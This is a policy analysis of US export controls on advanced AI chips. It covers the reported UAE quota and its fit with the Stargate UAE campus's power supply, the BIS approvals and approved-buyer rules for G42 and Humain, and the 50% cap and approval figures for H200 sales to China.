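The US companies' 1.2 million chips, if B300s, would amount to 4.1 million H100-equivalents. To stay within the earlier rule's limit of 7% per country, the companies would together have needed at least 58 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that a very large data centre Meta was planning in Louisiana would need about as many H100-equivalents as G42's share, so the companies would have needed the equivalent of roughly 40 to 60 such sites.

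### The electric power the chips would need

Neither government has published how it arrived at 500,000. The comparison below between the cap and the campus's power supply is only arithmetic, and the negotiators may have chosen the number differently.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, according to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). It will use GB300 systems, each with 72 chips. The market research firm TrendForce estimates that one such system draws about 140 kilowatts, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *'Stargate UAE' AI Datacenter to Begin Operation in 2026*. That is a little under 2 kilowatts per chip. For a full year's quota:

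500,000 ÷ 72 × 140 kW ≈ 970 megawatts

One year of the reported quota would therefore almost exactly fill Stargate UAE. The table extends the calculation, assuming all the chips are B300s.

| Reported quantity | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's share, one year | 100,000 | 0.34 million | 0.19 GW |
| Whole quota, one year | 500,000 | 1.7 million | 0.97 GW |
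| Whole quota, 2025 to 2027 | 1,500,000 | 5.1 million | 2.9 GW |
| Whole quota, 2025 to 2030 | 3,000,000 | 10.2 million | 5.8 GW |

At this rate the full 5 gigawatts could run about 2.6 million chips, a little over five years of the quota. A projection from Epoch AI gives a slightly higher number. Epoch expects that in early 2028 Stargate UAE will provide about 2.02 million H100-equivalents from 1,000 megawatts of IT power (the power that reaches the computing equipment). Five times that would equal about 3 million B300s, or six years of the quota.

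So a quota that ran from 2025 to 2030 would supply roughly enough chips to fill the campus. The match between these two round numbers may be a coincidence. The reported quota covers the whole country, and US companies could install their chips elsewhere in the UAE. If cooling and other overheads took a fifth of the 5 gigawatts, the campus could power about 2.1 million chips, or four years of the quota.

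Construction has been a tighter limit than the reported quota, at least for the Stargate UAE campus. Under the reported terms, the UAE could have imported a million chips in 2025 and 2026 together. By October 2026 the first 200 megawatts of the campus were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. That is enough power for about 100,000 chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives a target of 500 megawatts in 2026, but even that would run only about 260,000. The rest of the project would also strain the national grid. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, notes that the finished campus could consume a quarter as much power as the UAE currently uses.

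### The case for the agreement

Supporters mainly argued that the Gulf would build large data centres anyway and that the United States should want them to contain American chips. Sacks said Huawei would fill the gap if AI projects around the world lacked American technology. "We don't want to create demand for Huawei," he told a conference in July 2025 (Combs, 2025, *UAE and US working to 'get chips moving' after AI deal*). Chip companies had made the same argument against the AI Diffusion Rule. They also argued that the United States can monitor and influence foreign AI infrastructure if American companies supply it, but loses that ability if Chinese companies do (CNA, *What's at stake as the US gives Saudis access*).

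How much this justified depends on when Huawei could have delivered chips. Patel and colleagues, who favour the deal, write that Huawei did not then have enough capacity to sell its Ascend chips outside China, and conclude that the United States should win Gulf customers before that changes. But Huawei's lack of capacity also suggests that American negotiators had a strong position in May 2025, especially after BIS's warning about Ascend chips. If the UAE had no real alternative, the United States could have asked for a smaller quota or stricter conditions without losing the customer.

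The second benefit was money and electricity. American data-centre companies were running short of grid capacity, and Patel and colleagues argue that the Gulf could provide cheap power, as well as cheap capital for building in the United States. The matching condition was supposed to secure some of that capital by requiring the UAE, if it completed its 5 gigawatts, to back at least as much capacity in the United States.

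The published condition is looser than the one in the draft. Reuters' sources said that the draft would have required G42 to build a US facility for each one in the UAE. The White House version also lets the UAE "finance" US data centres, so it could meet the condition by investing in projects that others would have paid for. Neither government has published a deadline, a way to measure "as powerful" or a penalty for falling short. In May 2025, G42's cloud business ran a 10-megawatt data centre in Texas and a 70-megawatt campus in New York State, far less than the 1 gigawatt planned for the first phase in Abu Dhabi.

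Supporters answered many of the security worries by pointing to American control of most of the chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres and offer American-managed cloud services in the region. Companies like Microsoft and Oracle, which have a great deal to lose from breaking US export law, would hold four fifths of the chips, leaving the UAE in direct control of only a minority.

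The reported terms don't specify whether chips count against the share of the company that owns them or the company that operates or uses them. This matters for Stargate UAE, which G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. If chips count against their owner's share, a 1-gigawatt cluster would take up about five years of G42's allocation of 100,000 chips a year. If they count against the operator's or user's share, G42 could have the cluster and still buy its full allocation for its own cloud business. The 20/80 split may therefore restrict G42 much less than it seems to.

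### The case against it

Critics' most common objection was that the chips, or their computing power, would reach China. A source had told Reuters in February 2025 that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. Sacks thought such fears were "blown wildly out of proportion". He pointed out that a modern server rack is about 2.4 metres tall and weighs about 1,600 kilograms, and that an inspector could visit a data centre and count the racks.

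This is a reasonable safeguard against the theft of whole racks from a known building, but it does not address remote access, which leaves every rack in place. Hawkins and colleagues report that many opponents of the deal worried about remote access, and that it was unclear whether the administration would bar UAE data centres from training Chinese models. The customer checks promised in the Commerce Department's release could help if the operators know who their customers really are. Patel and colleagues recommend strict checks on anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power, but concede that shell companies can get around them. They give the example of TSMC, which unknowingly made most of the processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips because another company, Sophgo, placed the orders.

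G42 gave specific grounds for these worries because it had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese firms. Under American pressure, it began removing the equipment and selling the investments. Its agreement to divest from Huawei made possible Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would cut all its ties to China. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, called for "verifiable guardrails" before any more agreements went ahead.

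The UAE replied that G42 had already accepted American conditions and kept to them. The embassy cites a 2024 assurance agreement, developed with both governments, that binds G42 and Microsoft to security and export-control standards. Two months after the signing, some US officials were still unconvinced. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025), they discussed cutting off G42's direct access to chips, and the Commerce Department had no plans at that point to approve Nvidia chips for the company. The department approved a first order for G42 that November. The delay suggests that the draft's allocation of 100,000 chips a year for G42 did little to constrain officials who distrusted the company.

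Another objection is that, even if everyone followed the rules, G42 could train models outside the United States that are close to the best in the world. Its share alone, at 1 million H100-equivalents or more, would be over three times the 2027 ceiling for a validated company, which BIS had meant to lag about a year behind the frontier. Egan supports partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia only if frontier training stays in the United States and its closest allies and Gulf countries do not overtake the United States in computing power. The matching condition partly addresses the second requirement. Nothing in the published texts restricts training, though the AI Diffusion Rule had done so for validated companies.

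American companies that run their best models in Abu Dhabi would also have to store the model weights there. Weights take up only a few terabytes, which makes them much easier to steal than server racks. Patel and colleagues think the risk is manageable with several layers of protection, including secure storage, limits on how fast data can leave the site, unannounced inspections and background checks on staff. In the statement, Al Otaiba promises "extensive physical and cybersecurity protocols" but gives no standard outsiders could check them against.

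Critics also objected to the location. Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, in a Washington Post article that Combs quotes, called the plan to put so many chips in a "conflict-prone region" an error that would be hard to reverse. Supporters could point to decades of military cooperation and the American forces based in the UAE, but those bases also made the country a target. In March 2026 Iran attacked Gulf states that hosted American forces and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later Iran's military released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed how close it was to Al Dhafra Air Base.

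Work on the first phase continued, but the UAE is now reconsidering the single large campus, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which is based on a Reuters investigation. Planners are drawing up a network of smaller sites across the country, some of them underground and with their own air defences. Reuters could not establish whether the UAE had approved the new plan. If it goes ahead, the check that Sacks described will be considerably harder, because inspectors will have to count racks at many fortified sites, some of which may hold military systems.

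## From the annual figure to licences and approved buyers in the Gulf

Exporters still needed BIS's permission to ship advanced chips to the UAE after the two governments' May 2025 agreement. BIS first granted licences for US companies, then approved a limited quantity for G42, and in July 2026 stopped requiring licences for a short list of buyers. The Commerce Department published a quantity for only one of these steps, and it was much smaller than the reported 500,000 chips a year.

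### The first licences

BIS issued the first licences under the agreement in autumn 2025. They covered chips for US companies operating data centres in the UAE but none for G42, so officials who distrusted G42 had less to object to. BIS did not publish the quantities, so there is no official total to compare with the 400,000 chips a year that the reported terms set aside for US companies.

G42's turn came on 19 November 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, officials announced that G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The wording leaves some doubt about whether the two companies had to share this amount, but Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported it as 35,000 each. Counting each GB300 as one B300 processor, G42's approval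 comes to:

35,000 × 54,000 = 1.89 billion TPP

That is about 119,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.4 times what the AI Diffusion Rule had allotted the whole country for three years. It is also within 1% of the 1.899 billion TPP that the same rule would have let a national validated end user install by early 2026. The department did not explain how it chose the number, so the match may be a coincidence.

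The word "equivalent" makes this a limit on computing power, although the department did not say how it would count other chips. If it used TPP, G42 could have bought about 119,000 H200s instead, or 90,000 of AMD's MI325X. G42 may have wanted that flexibility. It said the approval would also support its work with the AI chip designers AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. The limit was a single total, and the department announced no date for allowing another 35,000.

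Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not describe. It said BIS was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements and would monitor compliance, so some details may still have been unsettled when the approvals became public. According to TradeArabia, G42 said its own compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern how it deployed the chips and had approval under BIS guidelines.

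G42 is also testing a system meant to give American officials a live view of its US-made chips and who is using them. The UAE Embassy quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, as calling this a voluntary framework, so it was probably not a licence condition.

Outsiders therefore don't know how often G42 must report, whether it must name its cloud customers, or what security standard its buildings must meet. BIS had published its requirements for validated end users on all three points in January 2025.

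### Approvals and deliveries compared with the quota

In May 2026, six months after the approval and a year after the agreement, the UAE's ambassador confirmed that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived and more were on the way. The embassy's account does not give the number of chips or name the recipient. The table compares the known quantities with the reported quota, again assuming all the chips are B300s.

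| Step | Date | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported quota for the UAE | Each year from 2025 | 500,000 | 1.7 million |
| G42's reported share of the quota | Each year from 2025 | 100,000 | 0.34 million |
| Licences for US operators | Autumn 2025 | Not published | Unknown |
| Approval for G42 | November 2025 | Up to 35,000 in total | 0.12 million |
| First delivery | Confirmed in May 2026 | Not published | Unknown |

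G42's approval covered 35% of its reported share for one year and 7% of the national quota. G42 would have needed nearly six approvals of that size to reach its reported share for 2025 and 2026 combined. The same comparison cannot be made for the whole country because most of the chips were supposed to go to US companies, and BIS has not released the quantities licensed to them.

Washington may not have dropped the larger number when it approved only 35,000 chips. Those chips need about 68 megawatts, a third of the capacity that was almost ready at Stargate UAE in October 2026, so BIS may have been approving chips about as fast as G42 could install them. In that case, BIS controlled the pace of sales through its licences, and the annual figure was at most a guide to how many more licences the UAE could expect.

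### Humain: the same approval without a quota

Humain, which is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, went through the same process. Neither government has published an annual figure for Saudi Arabia, and the press has not reported one like the UAE's. On the day of the approvals, Humain announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for new data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States. It also announced a joint venture with AMD and Cisco to build up to 1 gigawatt of AI infrastructure by 2030.

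BIS's approval covered about 6% of the 600,000 chips in Humain's plan. That share understates Humain's progress, because the plan includes chips for American sites, which need no export licence. Even if half the chips went to those sites, the other 300,000 would be more than eight times the quantity BIS approved.

The two companies received the same approval on the same day, although only the UAE, G42's home country, has a reported quota of half a million chips a year. There is no visible sign that the quota affected the size of G42's approval.

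In July 2026, BIS gave the UAE a standing status in the regulations. Saudi Arabia still has only licences, which officials can revoke for a particular product or user. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, that these licences "may be ephemeral". Each time Humain wants more chips, BIS can refuse, add conditions or approve a smaller amount.

Park attributes the difference partly to defence ties. The UAE has been a US Major Defense Partner since September 2024, a status that only India shares. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling. It is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. Links to China explain less of the difference because both countries have them. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and Emirati state funds still invest in China.

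### The July 2026 rule

The EAR sort countries into overlapping groups, and the UAE's place in them determined whether its buyers needed a licence. Until July 2026 the UAE was in Country Group D:4, which covers missile technology concerns. BIS was enforcing its chip licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. On 10 July it removed the UAE from D:4 and from D:3, which covers chemical and biological concerns, and added it to A:5, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Group A:5 consists mostly of close American allies.

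On its own, this move would have let any company in the UAE buy advanced chips without a licence, unless it had a parent in China or another embargoed country. To prevent this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the licence requirement for the UAE but exempted buyers on a new approved-entity list. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its efforts to prevent diversion. It added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its data centres with investment in American ones.

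The table summarises the list and how the rules treat buyers who are not on it. The third column covers Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that lets approved recipients obtain other sensitive goods without a licence, including some military items and the thermal cameras used to guard data centres.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
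| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None stated |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence needed, with favourable review | No | Not applicable |
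| All other buyers | Licence needed | No | Not applicable |

BIS left state-owned corporations off the list, along with the contractors and grantees of government agencies, so a state oil company that wants its own cluster has to apply like a private one.

The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the chips) and all the end users are on the list. For example, if a server maker sells 1,000 B300s to a distributor in Dubai, which delivers them to Core42, the distributor does not have to be on the list. But if Core42 later transfers 200 of those chips to an unlisted bank in the same country for the bank's own data centre, that transfer needs a licence.

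Under BIS's earlier guidance on computing services, the bank would not count as an end user if it only rented time on the same chips as a cloud customer. The list is therefore used to vet the companies that hold the chips, and most checks on customers are left to those companies and to other rules.

The exemption BIS gave G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days. According to the Federal Register text, it will "automatically expire" on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two firms have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list.

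BIS did not define "US company". Park points out that the phrase could require G42 to move its headquarters, accept an American parent or change its shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep G42's present status without restructuring. An American parent might be legally the simplest solution, because the approval of a listed US company extends to its subsidiaries, but it would mean giving up control of the UAE's main AI company.

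If the exemption lapses, G42 will again need licences for new chips, as it did in November 2025. The rule does not require G42 to return chips it already has, so it has a reason to take delivery of as many as it can before April. How many it can use depends on how quickly it finishes its data centres.

Other companies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether they qualify for the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. The rule gives no role to the Department of Defense, where some officials had doubted G42.

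BIS will judge each company case by case on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the company's ability to comply and its track record. According to the National Law Review, BIS had not explained what an application should contain, and the general provision on advisory opinions that it cited does not cover such requests. A mid-sized Emirati cloud company would therefore struggle to work out how to qualify.

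### What the November 2026 rule changed for the UAE

In July BIS had left part of this scheme with a weak legal basis. The regulations divide advanced chips into a more powerful class, which includes the B300s planned for Stargate UAE, and a less powerful one. BIS amended the rules for the less powerful class to name the UAE and exempt the approved buyers. It made no such amendment for the more powerful class, as a legal commentary published by Mondaq points out.

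For those chips, BIS relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which it had not yet repealed. BIS announced in the preamble, the explanatory text before the rule itself, that it would enforce this requirement in the UAE for everyone except approved buyers. G42's right to buy B300s without a licence depended on that announcement.

The rule of 19 November 2026 repealed the worldwide licence requirement. Because the UAE was no longer in group D:4, its unlisted buyers could then have bought the most powerful chips without a licence. To prevent this, BIS added a licence requirement for the UAE to the regulations, with an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved entities, according to Holland & Knight. The firm describes the requirement as new, but its main effect was to secure the July arrangement, since approved buyers remained exempt and everyone who had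 needed a licence in October still needed one.

American companies not on the UAE list face a stricter rule there than in some countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. In Malaysia, for example, any company headquartered in the United States can receive chips without a licence if BIS gets monthly reports, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). In the UAE, a smaller American cloud company has to get onto the list or find a supplier with a licence.

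The repeal also removed the validated end user programme for data centres and the unenforced allocation of 790 million TPP, the only quantity the United States had ever published for the UAE as a country.

Approved buyers did face one new restriction on whom they serve. BIS had warned in July that being on the list does not exempt buyers from the EAR's rules on prohibited end uses and end users. The November rule added a licence requirement to those rules for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement therefore applies to G42 and Microsoft in Abu Dhabi, even though both are on the list.

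### Whether any annual quantity still applies

No public text settles whether approved buyers in the UAE are still subject to an annual limit. The July rule specifies no number of chips, amount of TPP or counting period. It also lacks a way to enforce a quota, because BIS would have no licence application to refuse if an approved buyer exceeded it. The law firm Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) describes the rule as allowing "potentially significant quantities" of additional exports without a licence.

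If the unpublished May 2025 agreement contains a quota, the two governments would have to enforce it between themselves. The UAE could hold back orders, for instance, or BIS could threaten to take a buyer off the list.

The limit of 35,000 chips was part of an approval that G42 no longer needs, and no published text applies that total to purchases after 10 July 2026. The July rule also does not preserve the reported split that gave US companies four fifths of the chips. Until April 2027, the public rules would allow G42 to buy more than all eight American companies combined. Unlisted companies still face quantity limits, because an export licence covers a particular sale.

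### Vetting buyers instead of counting chips

An approved-buyer list, unlike a chip quota, stays current when Nvidia releases a new chip, because a judgement that Microsoft is trustworthy applies equally to B300s and their successors. Vetting buyers is also better suited to preventing diversion, since a thousand chips held by a front company are a greater risk than 50,000 in a data centre run by a careful operator. Approved buyers can plan a campus over several years without wondering whether they will get the next licence.

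The July rule saves little paperwork. BIS expects it to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all types of goods, and estimates the benefit at 25 hours and $950. But each of those applications could have covered tens of thousands of chips. BIS would have learned the quantity and the recipient before any chips shipped, and could have attached conditions. Exporters are now responsible for much of this work, and Skadden advises them to keep checking end uses, sanctions and records even when they need no licence.

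The public rules no longer limit how much computing power one country or company can accumulate, which is the larger loss. Even a trustworthy G42 could assemble a cluster big enough to train frontier models. The July rule provides for vetting buyers, as the validated end user programme did, but omits that programme's ceilings, regular reports and restrictions on training. BIS may have imposed some of these on G42 privately, through the May 2025 agreement or as a condition of approval, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

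A list also gives officials cruder leverage. With licences, BIS could approve 35,000 chips, see how G42 handled them and then decide on the next 35,000. Now it can only leave G42 on the list or remove it, and removal would cause a diplomatic rupture with a country that the United States has just promoted to its group of close allies. The expiry date restores some flexibility, because BIS must decide again in April 2027 and could then set a quantity.

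Choosing buyers by name also invites suspicion of favouritism, especially when the criteria are vague. EnterpriseAM reports that an Abu Dhabi company, Aryam Investment 1, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million transaction. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. They promised to investigate if they won Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and they won. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank, expects the debate to change but doubts that Washington will reverse its cooperation with the Gulf, because American cloud companies are now too committed there.

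## H200 sales to China: a cap set as a share of US shipments

The United States caps chip sales to China with a published formula, rather than a fixed number like the unpublished annual quota it reportedly agreed for the UAE. Since January 2026, American companies have been able to apply to sell certain older chips to China, up to half the number of those chips they have shipped to US customers. Analysts put the limit for Nvidia's H200 at between 790,000 and 1 million chips, about as much computing power as the UAE's reported quota would supply in six months. By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of almost 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers. Few are known to have reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government held them back.

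### Which sales qualify

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, and on 15 January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To qualify for that review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of 15,832. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, so close to the limit that BIS probably chose the number with that chip in mind. Nvidia's B200 and B300 are far too powerful to qualify.

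The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centres outside China, so Alibaba has a better chance of getting H200s for Hangzhou than for Singapore. BIS also limited case-by-case review to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America before sending them to China.

This detour lets the US government take a share of each sale. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on the H200 and the MI325X. The Constitution restricts taxes on exports, but the government can tax the chips when they arrive for testing, as CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains. If Nvidia declared the $27,000 that Chinese buyers reportedly pay, the tariff would come to $6,750 a chip.

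To get case-by-case review, an applicant must provide a set of certifications, including one on the 50% cap. Otherwise, BIS applies the old presumption of denial. BIS can still refuse an applicant who provides them all. It can also change the rule and approve exports above the cap, so CNAS regards the cap as a statement of current policy rather than a firm constraint.

### How the 50% cap works

For each chip model, the applicant must show that:

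TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The US total covers shipments from the model's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. Every H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP), so the cap amounts to one chip for China for every two shipped in the US. US sales of one model don't raise the cap for another, so a Chinese buyer can't get more computing power out of the cap by switching to a newer chip, as buyers in the UAE could under a quota of 500,000 "advanced chips".

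Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1.7 million H200s to US customers. The limit on exports to China is then half that number, or 850,000. If Nvidia has already exported 600,000, it can apply to export another 250,000. After that, it can raise the limit only by shipping more H200s to US customers.

American buyers have mostly stopped buying H200s. The table uses worldwide sales figures from *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The last column is half of each quarter's sales, which overstates the growth of the cap because it assumes that every chip sold was an H200 for use in the United States.

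| Quarter | H100s and H200s sold | Most the H200 cap could have grown |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 791,000 | 395,500 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 127,000 | 63,500 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 23,000 | 11,500 |

At the latest rate, US sales would add at most 46,000 chips a year to the cap. Chinese companies could buy 850,000 H200s in the first year and then almost none. Over three years they could buy about 940,000, compared with 2.55 million under an annual quota of 850,000. BIS wrote the limit as a proportion of US shipments, but for the H200 it works much like a fixed cumulative cap.

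BIS sets the cap as a share of US shipments, not of chips in use, so it does not fall when American owners scrap their H200s. Nvidia could raise the cap slightly by selling old stock cheaply in the US.

### How many chips the cap allows

Nvidia does not publish US sales by model, so outsiders must estimate them. The Institute for Progress and CNAS start from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025, and assume about half were H200s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* uses a similar total but counts all of those H200s as US sales.

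| Estimate | H200s sold | Share used in the United States | H200s allowed for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 2.1 million | 75% | 787,500 |
| CNAS | 2 million | 85% | 850,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2 million | 100% | 1 million |

AMD's MI325X adds little to the total allowed under the cap because it sold poorly. The Institute for Progress estimates that the cap allows about 29,600 MI325Xs. CNAS put the combined total for the H200 and MI325X at 890,000 H200-equivalents, or 2.3 million if BIS also licensed the H100 and every other chip that newly qualifies. Analysts did not expect BIS to license those other chips, because the tariff covers only the H200 and the MI325X.

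CNAS expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the cap would allow sales equal to 2.3 times that output. The Council on Foreign Relations gives a ratio of about 2.5, and the Institute for Progress about 4. These ratios depend on uncertain forecasts of Huawei's production. CNAS averaged one forecast of 300,000 Ascend 910C chips, which assumed a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, and another of 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 chips of a more powerful model.

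Huawei may have produced more than that. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts its capacity at about 750,000 chips a year. CNAS's figures imply that Huawei's 910C is equivalent to about three quarters of an H200. If all 750,000 chips were 910Cs, they would equal about 570,000 H200s, and the cap would allow H200 sales of about 1.6 times Huawei's annual output. That ratio will keep falling as Huawei expands, because the cap hardly grows.

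### The other certifications

BIS reserves the right to check any certification by any method it thinks appropriate. The table shows how much BIS could learn from evidence it would receive anyway, and what it would have to investigate or take on trust.

| Condition | Evidence BIS receives | What rests on a company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Exports stay within 50% of US shipments | Licences and export filings | The seller's US shipments, and where its customers use the chips |
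| Chips match the specifications in the application | Certificate from an independent US laboratory | Little |
| No delay to US orders | The seller's supporting data | Whether the stock, order and price data are complete |
| No diversion of manufacturing capacity | The seller's supporting data | What TSMC and memory makers would otherwise produce |
| No military or blacklisted users, including over a network | Names to compare with US blacklists | The recipient's customer checks and list of remote users |

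The laboratory test is the easiest condition to enforce. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses a sample from each shipment and confirms that the chips' TPP, memory and connection speeds do not exceed the figures in the application. The test would detect a shipment of B200s labelled as H200s, but not who will use the chips.

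To check the cap, BIS can total the exports because every legal export needs a licence. It has no such record of domestic sales because they do not need a licence. It could audit Nvidia's invoices, but an invoice to a cloud company does not prove that the chips stayed in the United States.

The promises about American supply are harder to judge. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, so exports from that stock might not have delayed anyone's order. But the Institute for Progress points out that the reported price for Chinese buyers, $27,000, was below American online prices of $30,000 to $34,000. If even one American customer would have bought at the Chinese price, the exports took chips from the US market. To check this, BIS would need Nvidia's order book, its delivery times and the prices it quoted to American and Chinese buyers.

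New H200 production almost certainly competes with American orders. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a B200 uses eight of the same kind, and memory makers had sold out for 2026. With a fixed supply of memory, making 100,000 H200s means making 75,000 fewer B200s. Since a B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second, American customers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. Nvidia can't know how TSMC would use the factory time if it weren't making H200s, so BIS would have to ask TSMC directly.

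The Council on Foreign Relations argues that a strict reading of the rule would block most or all exports, while a loose one would not address the original security concerns. It adds that BIS would struggle to prove that any company had knowingly made a false certification.

Compliance with the conditions on users depends mostly on the Chinese recipient, which must describe how it screens customers and list any remote users it expects from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including users whose parent companies are there. If it rents out the chips, it needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect Alibaba to report customers against the Chinese government's wishes, especially since Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services.

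A Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist, according to a Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It is unclear whether the chips came from a licensed shipment or the unofficial market.

### What BIS approved

The law requires BIS to share its confidential licensing data with the leaders of certain congressional committees on request. On 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast used his powers as a committee chairman to publish the China records, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868.

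Buyers on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies account for about 31% of the approved total: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The department replied that it followed the January rule. Being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself disqualify a buyer under that rule, which has its own definition of a military user.

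AMD's approvals are hard to reconcile with the cap. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* describes three approvals of about 75,000 chips each, for the ride-hailing company DiDi and for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. Together they total over seven times the 29,600 MI325Xs that the Institute for Progress thought the cap would allow. Epoch AI estimated that AMD had sold fewer than 122,000 MI325Xs worldwide. Even if all of those had gone to American users, the cap would be under 61,000, less than any one of the three approvals.

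BIS may be applying the cap to shipments instead of approvals, on the assumption that buyers won't use all their licences. The rule's wording allows this, because it limits what companies export. But BIS would then need a way to halt shipments under valid licences once a model reached its limit, and the rule does not provide one. Alternatively, AMD may have sold far more of these chips in the United States than outsiders think.

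If AMD received no other approvals, about 655,000 of the approved chips were H200s. That number is within every estimate of the H200 cap, and Nvidia could have supplied all of them from its unsold stock.

### What China accepted

Chinese officials resisted the chips from the start. In January 2026 customs authorities reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. By May, about ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy up to 75,000 each but held off after guidance from their government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. One reported worry was that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities because they had passed through the United States, a route Washington required for testing and taxation.

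In July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China then began to approve purchases one at a time. ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each by August, and several large internet companies had about that many by November. Officials had reportedly indicated that total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips.

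About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese import approval, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips should count as exports under the cap even though no mainland data centre can use them.

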